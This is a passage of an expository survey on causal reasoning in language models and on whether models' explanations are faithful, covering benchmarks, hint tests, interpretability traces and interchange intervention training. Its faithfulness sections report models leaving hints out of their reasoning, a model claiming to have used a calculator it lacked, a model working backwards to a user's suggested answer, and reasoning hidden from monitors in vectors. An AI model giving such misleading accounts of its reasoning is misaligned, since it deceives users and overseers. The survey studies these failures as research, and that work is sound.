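1. No arrow runs from treatment to severity, so treating everyone would leave half the patients severe.
2. Severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery. Among patients of equal severity, the observed recovery rates are therefore the rates that treating or not treating would produce.
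3. If the hospital treats everyone, recovery is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75.
4. If it treats no one, recovery is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60.
5. The treatment raises recovery by 0.15, so the answer is yes.

This explanation is much better than any in the earlier designs. A reader can see what the answer depends on and why the raw rates mislead, and can change any number and work out the solver's new answer.

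The first two steps, however, come from the graph, not from the numbers. Suppose the hospital recorded severity a week after treatment began, and the treatment makes some patients severely ill. The arrow then runs from treatment to severity, and the extra severe cases are part of the treatment's effect. The solver therefore makes no adjustment, compares 0.66 with 0.72, and returns "no". The probabilities are the same as before and both graphs fit them perfectly, so no amount of data of this kind could show which answer is right.

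The solver also relies on the unchecked assumption that nothing else affects both treatment and recovery. If doctors preferred to treat younger patients, who recover more often anyway, 0.75 would be too high. The result is an average, so the trace can't show whether the treatment caused a particular patient's recovery.

Formal checking still depends on the graph. The trace's first two steps follow from Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting statements about interventions. In cases like this one, the rules turn such a statement into one about observed data. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DoVerifier, a program that searches for a chain of such steps from a model's formula to the correct one. This helps with grading because a correct formula can look quite different from the one in the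 answer key. For the small model Mistral-7B on CLadder, exact matching accepted 58 percent of the formulas and DoVerifier accepted 94 percent. But DoVerifier's proofs hold only for the graph it is given, and that graph may come from the language model.

### Causal engines on real data

CLadder supplies the graph and the numbers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the benchmark therefore doesn't test whether the available evidence justifies a causal conclusion, which is often the hard part in practice.

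Several newer systems work from data instead. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) describes ORCA, which connects a language model to existing causal inference software such as DoWhy. *Causal MAS* (2025) describes Causal-Copilot, in which a language model interprets the user's question and a selection module picks a method from a large library. These systems do the arithmetic reliably, but choosing a method means accepting its assumptions. Matching, for example, compares treated patients with similar untreated ones, and it gives the right answer only if the data include every factor that affects both treatment and recovery.

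*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, using purpose-built software and a fixed analysis plan, recovered the true effect in nine of ten artificial datasets. The paper also uses a real case, in which an experiment found that job training raised people's 1978 earnings by an average of $1,794. The agent has to estimate that figure from non-experimental data alone. Economists have quoted the number for decades, so the model may reproduce it from its training data, a possibility the designers recognise they must rule out. One way would be to add $1,000 to the 1978 earnings of everyone who had the training. If the agent calculates the effect from the data, its estimate should rise by $1,000 instead of staying the same.

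### How well models do without a solver

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and tested a range of models on them without tools. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a simple statistical method, on superficial features such as the question's length, the first two probabilities in it, and whether it contains words like "increase" or "not". The table shows accuracy in percent, overall and on two of the ten question types.

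| System | All questions | Fixed-rule counterfactuals | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 67.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3 | 62.2 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning first | 91.7 | 88.9 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 70.1 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning first | 94.7 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 72.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning first | 93.5 | 93.4 | 69.7 |
| Random forest | 86.8 | 48.6 | 100.0 |

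The random forest can't represent a causal graph, but it beats every model that answers without reasoning first because the generated questions contain clues. For instance, many questions about a treatment's average effect give the outcome's probability without and with the treatment, and comparing those two numbers is nearly always enough to answer correctly. (In the hospital example, comparing 0.72 with 0.66 would give the wrong answer.) CLadder has been public since 2023, and small open models trained on 16,000 of its questions all scored above 94 percent. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the leading models have most likely learned its superficial patterns too.

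They also removed parts of the questions. Removing the background and the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities instead, models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance, although nobody could calculate the answer from what was left. GPT-5.2 was sensitive to wording. It always answered one question correctly until they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", and then it was almost always wrong.

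These results seriously undermine the use of a high CLadder score as proof of causal reasoning, but they are less convincing as proof that a model doesn't reason causally. A person who lost the graph could often reconstruct it from the variable names and the list of probabilities, and a person who lost the numbers could still guess from general knowledge. A more informative test would keep the numbers and reverse an arrow so that the right answer changes, as in the hospital example. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues did something similar with their diagrams, and when the model saw only the diagram, its answers usually changed to match.

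The table also contains evidence against the shortcut theory. Collider bias arises when two unrelated things seem connected because both affect who ends up in the sample. In CLadder, the answer to these questions depends only on whether the wording includes "not", so the random forest gets them all right. This is the easiest shortcut in the test, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scores 69.7 percent even with reasoning. On the fixed-rule counterfactuals, which involve no chance, the random forest does no better than guessing, while the two newest models score 93 to 94 percent with reasoning. The known shortcuts can't explain those high scores, although there may be others that nobody has found.

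### What tools add

There is little direct evidence about how much a solver would improve these scores. In *CausalEval*, Yu and colleagues describe a 2023 comparison by Nick Pawlowski and colleagues, who gave language models access to a causal expert system. The models made more mistakes when a language model further processed the system's output than when simple Python tools did. This favours code over CARE-CA's approach, which leaves everything after the lookup to the language model.

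In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) let ordinary models write and run Python while working on eight tasks. DeepSeek V3's average score rose from 39.6 to 47.3 with code alone, and to 67.2 when the prompt also included two examples of successful solutions. DeepSeek R1, a version trained to reason at length, scored 54.7. Qwen 3 30B got slightly worse with code alone. None of the tasks was causal, so the gains may not carry over to causal reasoning. CLadder leaves little room for improvement anyway, since GPT-5.5 already gets 94.7 percent without a solver. The stronger reason to use a solver is that people can check its calculation.

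### Are language models "causal parrots"?

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, gave the best-known argument that language models don't reason about causes. A scientist can learn that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places and inferring the relationship, while a reader can learn it from Wikipedia. In their view, a language model learns only in the second way. It picks up correlations between words that happen to state causal facts, and recites them.

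Language models trained only on text often answer questions about interventions correctly, even though, according to a theorem about Pearl's ladder, observations can't settle such questions without causal assumptions. Zečević and colleagues argue that the text already contains these assumptions, because people wrote them down. It also contains false ones, which would explain why models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

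A model that only recited facts should do badly on questions that contradict them. The original CLadder release includes one set of questions that uses nonsense words for the variables and another in which the causes defy common sense. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1 and 95.2 percent on these sets, about the same as on the ordinary questions, so it must have used something other than remembered facts. It may have learned the generator's patterns instead, as Clarke and colleagues think. That is a different objection from the claim that models only recite facts, and the collider results count against it.

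Clarke and colleagues' other main evidence is CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. Every commercial model they tried scored between 48.6 and 52.2 percent, no better than chance. These scores are hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same despite differing enormously in ability, and reasoning before answering made no difference, so a mismatch between the prompt and the questions seems at least as likely an explanation as a complete inability to reason about counterfactuals. The random forest scored 79.1 percent, which suggests that the answer key isn't random.

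The claim that language models "cannot be causal" is therefore too strong for models that answer such questions correctly with made-up variables. But the point about where models get their causal facts still stands, and it matters more once a solver does the calculating, because someone still has to supply the graph. If a language model draws an arrow from severity to treatment, it probably does so because it has read that doctors treat the sickest patients first. The arrow is usually right, but it may be wrong for a hospital that recorded severity after treatment, and the solver's trace would look equally sound in both cases.

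A model could run experiments instead of relying on what it has read. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) tests this by giving an agent a limited budget to buy observations and interventions and asking it to find the direct causes of an outcome. With larger budgets and better tools, the agents tested more of the possible causes, but they still never held the other candidates fixed while testing one.

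## Written reasoning: whether a model's own account names the causes of its answer

A language model often supplies the causal graph from which a solver calculates an answer. To find out why the model drew an arrow, a user can ask it or read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. This chain of thought is an explicit module that the model writes for itself, and it is the only explanation available to most people who use a language model.

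*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a juggler with 16 balls. Half are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. A model that writes out its reasoning calculates that there are 16 ÷ 2 = 8 golf balls and 8 ÷ 2 = 4 blue golf balls, then answers "4". Users first got this behaviour by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, and developers now train models to do it without being asked.

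The model predicts the final "4" from all the text before it, including the question and the steps. The steps can help produce the answer, but the network can also work it out internally from the question without using them. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates two kinds of faithfulness. Reasoning has causal faithfulness if the answer depends on it, and explanatory faithfulness if it accurately describes how the model decided.

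Whether written reasoning causes an answer is separate from whether it correctly describes the cause. An explanation that the model writes after its answer can't have caused that answer, but it may still describe the cause correctly. A model might also settle on "yes" internally, write an argument for "yes", and then base its answer on that argument. The answer would depend on the written steps, but those steps wouldn't include the reason the model initially favoured "yes".

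### Hints, cuts and planted mistakes

In the best-known test of whether a model's explanation is faithful, the experimenter adds a hint to a question. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The experimenter then adds "A professor thinks the answer is C" and asks again. If the model switches to C, the hint changed the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention the professor.

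Miles Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023. In one, they gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but almost never mentioned the pattern in their written reasoning. That year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested causal faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short or planting a mistake in it. If someone changes the juggler's 8 golf balls to 6, for example, a model that relies on its written steps should answer 3. Lanham and colleagues found that how much models relied on their written steps varied greatly from task to task.

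In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave hints to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, the models usually didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

Hint tests are good at catching omissions because the experimenter knows one cause of the changed answer, but they can't show whether the rest of the model's account is accurate. A model that mentions the professor may still leave out other influences, and if the professor's hint doesn't change the answer, the experimenter has nothing to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that newer models fall for such hints less and less often, so the test becomes less informative whether or not their explanations have improved. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its report on Claude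 Sonnet 4.5, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

Cutting a model's written steps or planting mistakes in them has a different weakness, because an unchanged answer is ambiguous. The model may have ignored the steps, or it may have used them at first and then recovered the answer from the question when they failed, as in Hall's case of the two rocks. It may also have corrected the planted mistake. This ambiguity is likely to matter more as models improve, because a more capable model can work out more answers without written steps.

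### How Claude added 36 and 59

Looking inside the network avoids some of these problems. The clearest case is the sum 36 + 59. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 and explained its answer by describing the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the model got 95 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a simplified copy of the network built from components that people can label by looking at the texts that activate them.

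Claude adds 36 and 59 by two routes. One is approximate. A component for adding something near 57 feeds a component for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a component for a sum near 92. The other route is exact but covers only the last digit. It combines a first number ending in 6 with a second ending in 9 and gives a sum ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Lindsey and colleagues also put the sum to Claude as an ordinary question and then asked how it had got the answer. They found that the same routes had produced the 95.

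Claude replied that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method is valid, and part of it matches the trace, because the network does combine the 6 with the 9. But nothing in the trace corresponds to carrying a 1 or adding the tens digits, and the reply leaves out the rough estimate.

A user can check whether 95 is right with the schoolbook method, but predicting when Claude will get a sum wrong requires knowing the method it used, because the two methods can fail in different ways. If the rough estimate were 82 instead of 92, the network might answer 85, and a user who had read about carrying would wrongly look for the error in the carrying step.

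Lindsey and colleagues tested part of their account by intervening on the component for "6 plus 9", which is also active when Claude completes certain journal citations. In these citations, Claude has to add the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. When they replaced the component with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the last-digit route affects the output, but it doesn't rule out carrying, since the schoolbook method also starts with the last digits. Changing only the rough estimate would distinguish the two methods better, because carrying doesn't use an estimate.

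They also compared three pieces of written reasoning. In the first, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and did compute that internally. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the trace contained no sign of a calculation. In the third, Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user supplied a final answer of 4. Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine.

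Changing the user's suggested answer distinguished the first case from the third. On the cosine problem, the written steps changed to reach each new suggestion, while on the square root problem Claude kept arriving at 8. A reader who saw only one version of each text would have missed this difference.

This method can find causes that no experimenter planted, but it often fails. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the network did. They also had a good idea of what they would find when they chose the cosine example. Anthropic says a person needs a few hours to understand one trace, even for a prompt of tens of words, so nobody can check long chains of thought this way yet.

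### Phi-CCT: do mentions match influence?

Siegel and colleagues use an approach that takes less work. They insert a word into a question and record whether the answer changes and whether the new explanation mentions the word, then count the results across many different insertions. In their examples, the open model Qwen2.5-72B judges whether a statement follows from a short text.

One text describes a teacher warning her students in a museum, paired with the statement that she wants them to enjoy a field trip. The model classifies the statement as neither supported nor contradicted. After the experimenters insert "exultantly" before "enjoy", the model's answer changes to "contradiction", and its explanation gives the exultant enjoyment as the reason. Another text describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, paired with the statement that he is outdoors. When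 the experimenters describe the building as "greyish", the answer changes from "neither" to "supported". The explanation is that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it does not mention the greyish building.

An earlier measure, by Pepa Atanasova and colleagues, counts how often explanations mention the words that changed an answer. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation. The Phi-CCT, short for phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test, prevents this by also counting the words that made no difference. It is the correlation, over a whole dataset, between whether the inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it:

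Phi-CCT = (a × d − b × c) ÷ √((a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d))

Here *a* is the number of words that changed the answer and were mentioned, and *b* is the number that changed it but were not mentioned. Of the words that didn't change the answer, *c* were mentioned and *d* were not. A score of 1 means mentions match influence perfectly, and 0 means they carry no information about it. The table gives three invented cases.

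| Case | a | b | c | d | Influential words mentioned | Phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective explanations | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Explanations that repeat the question | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Selective explanations, influence rare | 30 | 20 | 190 | 760 | 60% | 0.21 |

In the second case, the formula divides zero by zero, and researchers count the result as 0. The explanations in the first and third cases are equally informative, since both mention 60 percent of the influential words and 20 percent of the others. But the score halves in the third case because only one word in 20 changes an answer. This is a practical problem because randomly inserted words rarely change a model's answer. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, F-AUROC, which depends only on the percentages of influential and other words mentioned. It gives 0.70 in both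 the first and third cases, where 0.5 means no information.

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models with between 500 million and 72 billion weights and found that larger and more capable models scored better on every measure. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar trend with a different test, in which the model edits the input in a way that should change its own answer and the experimenters check whether it does. Each doubling in model size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

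The Phi-CCT catches both omissions and indiscriminate mentions, but it doesn't check whether an explanation describes a word's effect correctly. An explanation that called "greyish" irrelevant would count as mentioning it, even though the word had reversed the answer. The test also misses paraphrases, and it covers only the inserted word. Suppose a model's answer to every version of a question depends on a prejudice about the people in it. If the inserted word has no effect and the explanation doesn't mention it, the model gets full credit even if the explanation omits the prejudice.

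### Training a model to mention what changed its answer

If a measure is hard to game, developers can train on it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) did so with two open models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In one of their examples, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers "to be helpful". If adding the word "secretly" to the question changes the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

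The first of two kinds of training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The correlation between their answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But this didn't carry over to the models' explanations, which often stated that the word had no effect, so detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills.

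The second kind of training used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its explanation mentioned a word that had changed the answer or left out one that had not. Half of the words in the training data were influential, so a model that always or never mentioned them would get only half the reward. After this training, the Phi-CCT for inserted words was 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. Cheah and colleagues also tested hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" and report scores of 0.66 and 0.61. They give the same two figures for the yes-or-no training, so at least one pair may be a copying error.

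The trained models also did well on new sets of questions, but the skill barely transferred from one kind of influence to another. Llama, trained only on inserted words, scored 0.18 on the teacher's hints. Training on the hints didn't help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. This limitation is serious because developers most need models to disclose the influences that no one thought to train on.

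Two other explanations could account for part of the gain. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which words changed the answers. They never updated those records, although training can alter how a model answers. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come about because the model's decisions drifted towards the old records. The models may also have learned which words usually change an answer. "Secretly" would make most readers suspicious of Jordan, so a model could guess that the word mattered without detecting anything about its own decision. A useful control would be to train a second model to make the same predictions about the first. If the second model did equally well, the first would not need special access to its own workings to make those predictions.

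The trained explanations were also shorter, particularly when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to name the wrong factor, but they give the reader less to check. Cheah and colleagues found no sign that the models were copying the question to earn the reward.

### Do explanations help predict what a model will do?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations help predict its answers to similar questions, as they should if they describe the model's criteria correctly. They gave 18 models short profiles, such as a patient's symptoms or an employee's job, and asked each for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Other language models then predicted the original model's judgement on a real profile that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

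Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 80 percent with it, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33 percent. Explanations from all 18 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, helped on average, with gains ranging from 11 to 37 percent. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations, but Mayne and colleagues saw no clear trend with size among the commercial models. They suggest that size stops mattering much once a model is moderately capable.

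A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if it came from a different model than the answer did. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2 to 28.0 percent for Claude 4.5. It fell slightly in all five families, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about its own criteria that another model's explanations lack. But the replacement explanations still provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of what helps a predictor seems to be reasoning that capable models share.

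The average also includes cases, 6 to 15 percent depending on the model, in which the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved, so the men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

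Chance variation in a model's answers can't explain most of the shortfall. Knowing Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have given a predictor a gain of 78 percent, compared with 36 percent from the model's explanations. The explanations helped most on diabetes cases (43 percent) and least on moral dilemmas (6 percent).

This test can expose a false principle that a hint test would not check, but it can also pass an explanation that names the wrong cause. If a model judges income by occupation but its explanation names education, the explanation may still predict its answers well, because the two are usually correlated in real profiles. Mayne and colleagues tested models with no obvious incentive to mislead, and they say it is unclear whether the results hold for a model that has one.

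Results with human readers have varied. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which people found a model's explanations very convincing, but how convincing the explanations were did not correlate with how well they helped people predict the model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested people and language models before and after they saw explanations, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive. Sun treats usefulness as separate from faithfulness and plausibility, which is sensible because a user may predict a model correctly without knowing how it works.

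### Texts with a known causal structure

A better check would compare an explanation with the measured effect of each factor on the model's answer. This requires pairs of texts that differ only in the factor and in whatever else it would change. If the factor is a job applicant's education, changing one word is not enough, because a different education would normally affect the rest of the CV.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, solve this by writing the causal graph first. Their three datasets consist of CV statements, patients' descriptions of their symptoms, and interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work. In the CV graph, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which affect the applicant's quality. To make a pair of texts:

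1. A program draws a value for each variable from the graph, with some random noise.
2. GPT-4o writes a text from these values, a fictional author's background and a template.
3. The program changes one variable and recalculates everything that depends on it, keeping the noise the same.
4. GPT-4o writes the second text with the same background and template.

The experimenters then run the model they want to explain on both texts. The difference between its two predictions is the effect of the change, which they can compare with an explanation. Their main measure is how often an explanation method ranks the effects of two changes correctly. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

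The best method averaged 0.74. It takes a text, finds a similar text with the changed value, and compares the model's predictions for the two. A popular alternative, which asks a language model to rewrite the text with the change, scored only 0.49, although it had done best on CEBaB, an older benchmark of short restaurant reviews edited by hand. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which is different from reproducing how a change works through a causal graph.

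Toker and colleagues tested methods that give each concept a score, so their results don't show how accurate written self-explanations are. The same pairs could be used to check a written claim such as "I gave most weight to education", but the comparison would need care because changing an applicant's gender in LIBERTy can also change their education. The measured effect of gender can therefore be large even if the model responds only to education, and an explanation that names only education would be correct about what the model used. The known graph describes how the texts were produced, but not how the model gets from a text to its prediction.

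### Drawing a causal graph of the model's own concepts

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, try to draw that second graph. For a diagnosis task, the arrows might run from "headache" and "sensitivity to light" to the model's prediction of "migraine". They applied the method to Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, always using the same model for each step:

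1. The model classifies a set of texts.
2. It proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, and marks which classes each concept supports in each text.
3. It rewrites a text to change one concept, such as by removing the sentence about light. The program keeps the new text if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. The next rewrite starts from there, which produces a chain of related texts.
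4. A causal discovery program looks for dependencies among the concepts and predictions in all the texts, and draws the arrows.

The chains matter because a few hundred real texts contain only some of the possible combinations of symptoms. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues report that the concepts with arrows into a given node predict it better than other sets of concepts, and that the graphs stabilize as the chains grow. The three models used similar concepts on LIBERTy's artificial medical texts, but on natural texts each model used different ones.

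The researchers acknowledge that no true graph exists to compare these with. There are two further reasons to doubt that the graphs explain the predictions. First, the method assumes, without experimental evidence, that the text affects the prediction only through the listed concepts. The finished graph therefore omits any path that bypasses them, whether or not the model uses one. Second, the value of "headache" is the model's own rating of which diagnoses the symptom supports. If the model arrives at migraine first, it may then mark every symptom as evidence for migraine, and the arrow from symptom to diagnosis would point the wrong way. This resembles leakage in concept bottlenecks, where a concept's value contains part of the answer.

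The graph is in effect an organised self-explanation, because the model supplies the concepts, their values and the rewritten texts. Checking whether the network computes with these concepts would require changing its internal states, as interchange intervention training does.

### Reasoning in vectors and printing it as words

The designs so far assume that the reasoning is written in words. A model can also reason by feeding its internal state back as its next input, without choosing a word. This is faster, but the intermediate steps are vectors that nobody can read. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents HybridAgent, a system that alternates between the two. It uses text for tool calls, key steps and answers, and vectors for much of the reasoning in between.

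A small added network converts each internal state into a vector like those the model uses for words. A person can then read an unwritten step by looking up the word whose vector is closest. Zou and colleagues call the resulting string of words, which the model never wrote, pseudo-text. To test whether the answers depend on these steps, they altered the vectors on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in percent for models with 8 and 14 billion weights.

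| Change to the unwritten steps | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Each vector replaced by that of its nearest word | 82.6 | 87.2 |
| No unwritten steps allowed | 80.4 | 78.8 |
| Vectors shuffled within each stretch | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| Vectors taken from another problem | 44.8 | 48.6 |
| Vectors of random words | 41.2 | 44.6 |

The second row is the most informative. The system loses only one or two points when the experimenters replace the vectors with exactly what a reader of the pseudo-text would see. So on average the words preserve nearly everything in the vectors that the system needs to get the right answer. Few written chains of thought have passed such a direct test. The result is less surprising because training pushed each vector towards the vector for a word in an ordinary written solution.

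Steps from another problem lowered accuracy by about 40 points, far more than having no unwritten steps. The answers clearly depend on what the vectors contain, and Xu and Fu similarly found that a wrong causal graph did more harm than none. But random words lowered accuracy slightly more than steps from another problem did, and Zou and colleagues report only how often the answers were right. The results therefore don't show whether a wrong step leads to the particular wrong answer it implies. An experimenter could test that by changing one "8" in the pseudo-text to "6", as with the juggler, and checking whether the answer changes from 4 to 3. The pseudo-text also doesn't show what the network does between steps. Claude's two routes to 95, for example, both ran within a single step, before it had written a word.

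Zou and colleagues also tested whether the visible text is enough to monitor the system. Another language model, reading only that text, could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as it could for a system that writes everything out, although the 14-billion-weight HybridAgent showed only 284 tokens per problem instead of 497. This helps catch mistakes, but a monitor can recognise a wrong answer without knowing what caused it.

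Another difficulty is that only the company running the system could read the unwritten steps. Zou and colleagues present this as an advantage because it protects the company's methods from copying. The company could check the pseudo-text for signs of trouble, but a user who wanted to know why the system gave an answer would see only the part it wrote down.

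## Interchange intervention training: building a causal graph into the network and checking it

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues drew causal graphs of the concepts a model might be using, but did not test whether the network computes with them. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) instead write the causal graph first, then train a network until chosen parts of it play the roles of the graph's variables. The graph is an unusual explicit module because the finished network runs without it. It guides the training and afterwards serves as the explanation, so its usefulness depends on whether the network computes as the graph describes.

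### Matching changes with matching effects

A causal model is a causal graph with a rule for calculating each variable from the variables that point to it. It is a *causal abstraction* of a network if matching changes to the two always have matching effects. To compare them, someone has to choose an alignment, which assigns each variable to a part of the network.

The Stanford AI Lab explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose its answers are always right. It could still be adding the numbers in any order, or all at once. One hypothesis is that it first adds x and y to get a partial sum, S, and then adds z:

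S = x + y

answer = S + z

An experimenter who suspects that a certain group of neurons holds S can test this with an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs called the base and the source:

1. Run the causal model on the base, 1, 2, 3. S is 3 and the answer is 6.
2. Run it on the source, 4, 5, 6. S is 9 and the answer is 15.
3. Run it on the base again, but set S to 9. The answer is now 9 + 3 = 12.
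4. Make the same change in the network. Record the activity of the chosen neurons on 4, 5, 6, copy it into the run on 1, 2, 3, and read the output.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, and it is striking because 12 is the wrong answer to both sums. But it doesn't show which two numbers the network added first. Each source number is 3 more than the base number it replaces, so swapping in the partial sum of any two source numbers raises the answer by 6. The Stanford AI Lab uses the base 1, 3, 5 with the same source, so each partial sum gives a different output.

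| What the neurons hold | Output for base 1, 2, 3 | Output for base 1, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 9 |
| x | 9 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 15 |

Experimenters therefore test many pairs and report the interchange accuracy:

interchange accuracy = pairs for which network and causal model give the same output ÷ all pairs tested

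If this is 100 percent across all possible pairs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment. With numbers from 1 to 10 there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so experimenters often test a random sample.

A network can give the right output for every input and still fail interchange tests. Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are true. Each of its two neurons is supposed to represent one input, but the other input also affects it slightly. When both inputs are true, the neurons add up to 1.05, just above the threshold of 1. If an experimenter then replaces the first neuron's value with its value from a run where only the first input is true, the causal model still outputs "true", because the first input is true in both runs. But the neuron's value drops from 0.50 to 0.45, the total falls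 to exactly 1, and the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the interchange accuracy is 81.25 percent.

### Turning the test into training

Interchange intervention training uses these swaps to adjust the network. For the three-number network, it would work like this:

1. The designers assign S to a group of neurons before training starts.
2. The computer picks a base and a source, and makes the same swap in the causal model and the network.
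3. It penalises the network for any difference from the causal model's answer, such as 10 instead of 12.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, including the weights that produced the copied activity in the source run.

Ordinary training on correct sums continues at the same time. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the penalty reaches zero over all pairs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. In the tiny "both true" network, one such adjustment raised interchange accuracy to 100 percent.

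They then tried the method on three larger tasks. In the first, an image network receives a picture of four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer, which is the top-right digit for 0 to 3, the bottom-left for 4 to 6 and the bottom-right for 7 to 9. The training pictures left out some combinations. For example, a 1, 2 or 3 never appeared at the top right. The table shows results on the missing combinations, in percent.

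| Training | Correct answers | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Ordinary, plus naming each digit from the internal states | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Ordinary, plus pictures with digits swapped | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Interchange | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| Interchange, plus naming each digit | 96.0 | 96.6 |
| Interchange, with swaps only between matching positions | 0.1 | 16.9 |

The last row weakens the case that the causal graph alone produced the gain. The full method also copies activity from one position to another, so the network trains with a 3 at the top right even though no training picture has one there. When Geiger and colleagues allowed only swaps between matching positions, the gain disappeared. Swapping digits in the pictures, which also supplies the missing combinations, worked nearly as well as the full method.

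In the second task, a network had to follow commands to find an object in a grid. Combining interchange training with training on the intermediate values raised its success on new combinations of size and other features from 41.7 to 74.8 percent. Its success on routes in a new direction rose from 0 to 14.7 percent, and interchange accuracy on those routes was only 11.8 percent, so the graph would be a poor explanation of how this network handles new directions.

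The third task gives the best evidence that the method does something ordinary training doesn't. The language model BERT had to judge whether one artificial sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Training on recombined sentences produced nearly perfect answers but very low interchange accuracy. Interchange training brought both close to 100 percent, as long as the designers assigned the variable to the middle layer or a later one.

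### Dependence and meaning in one test

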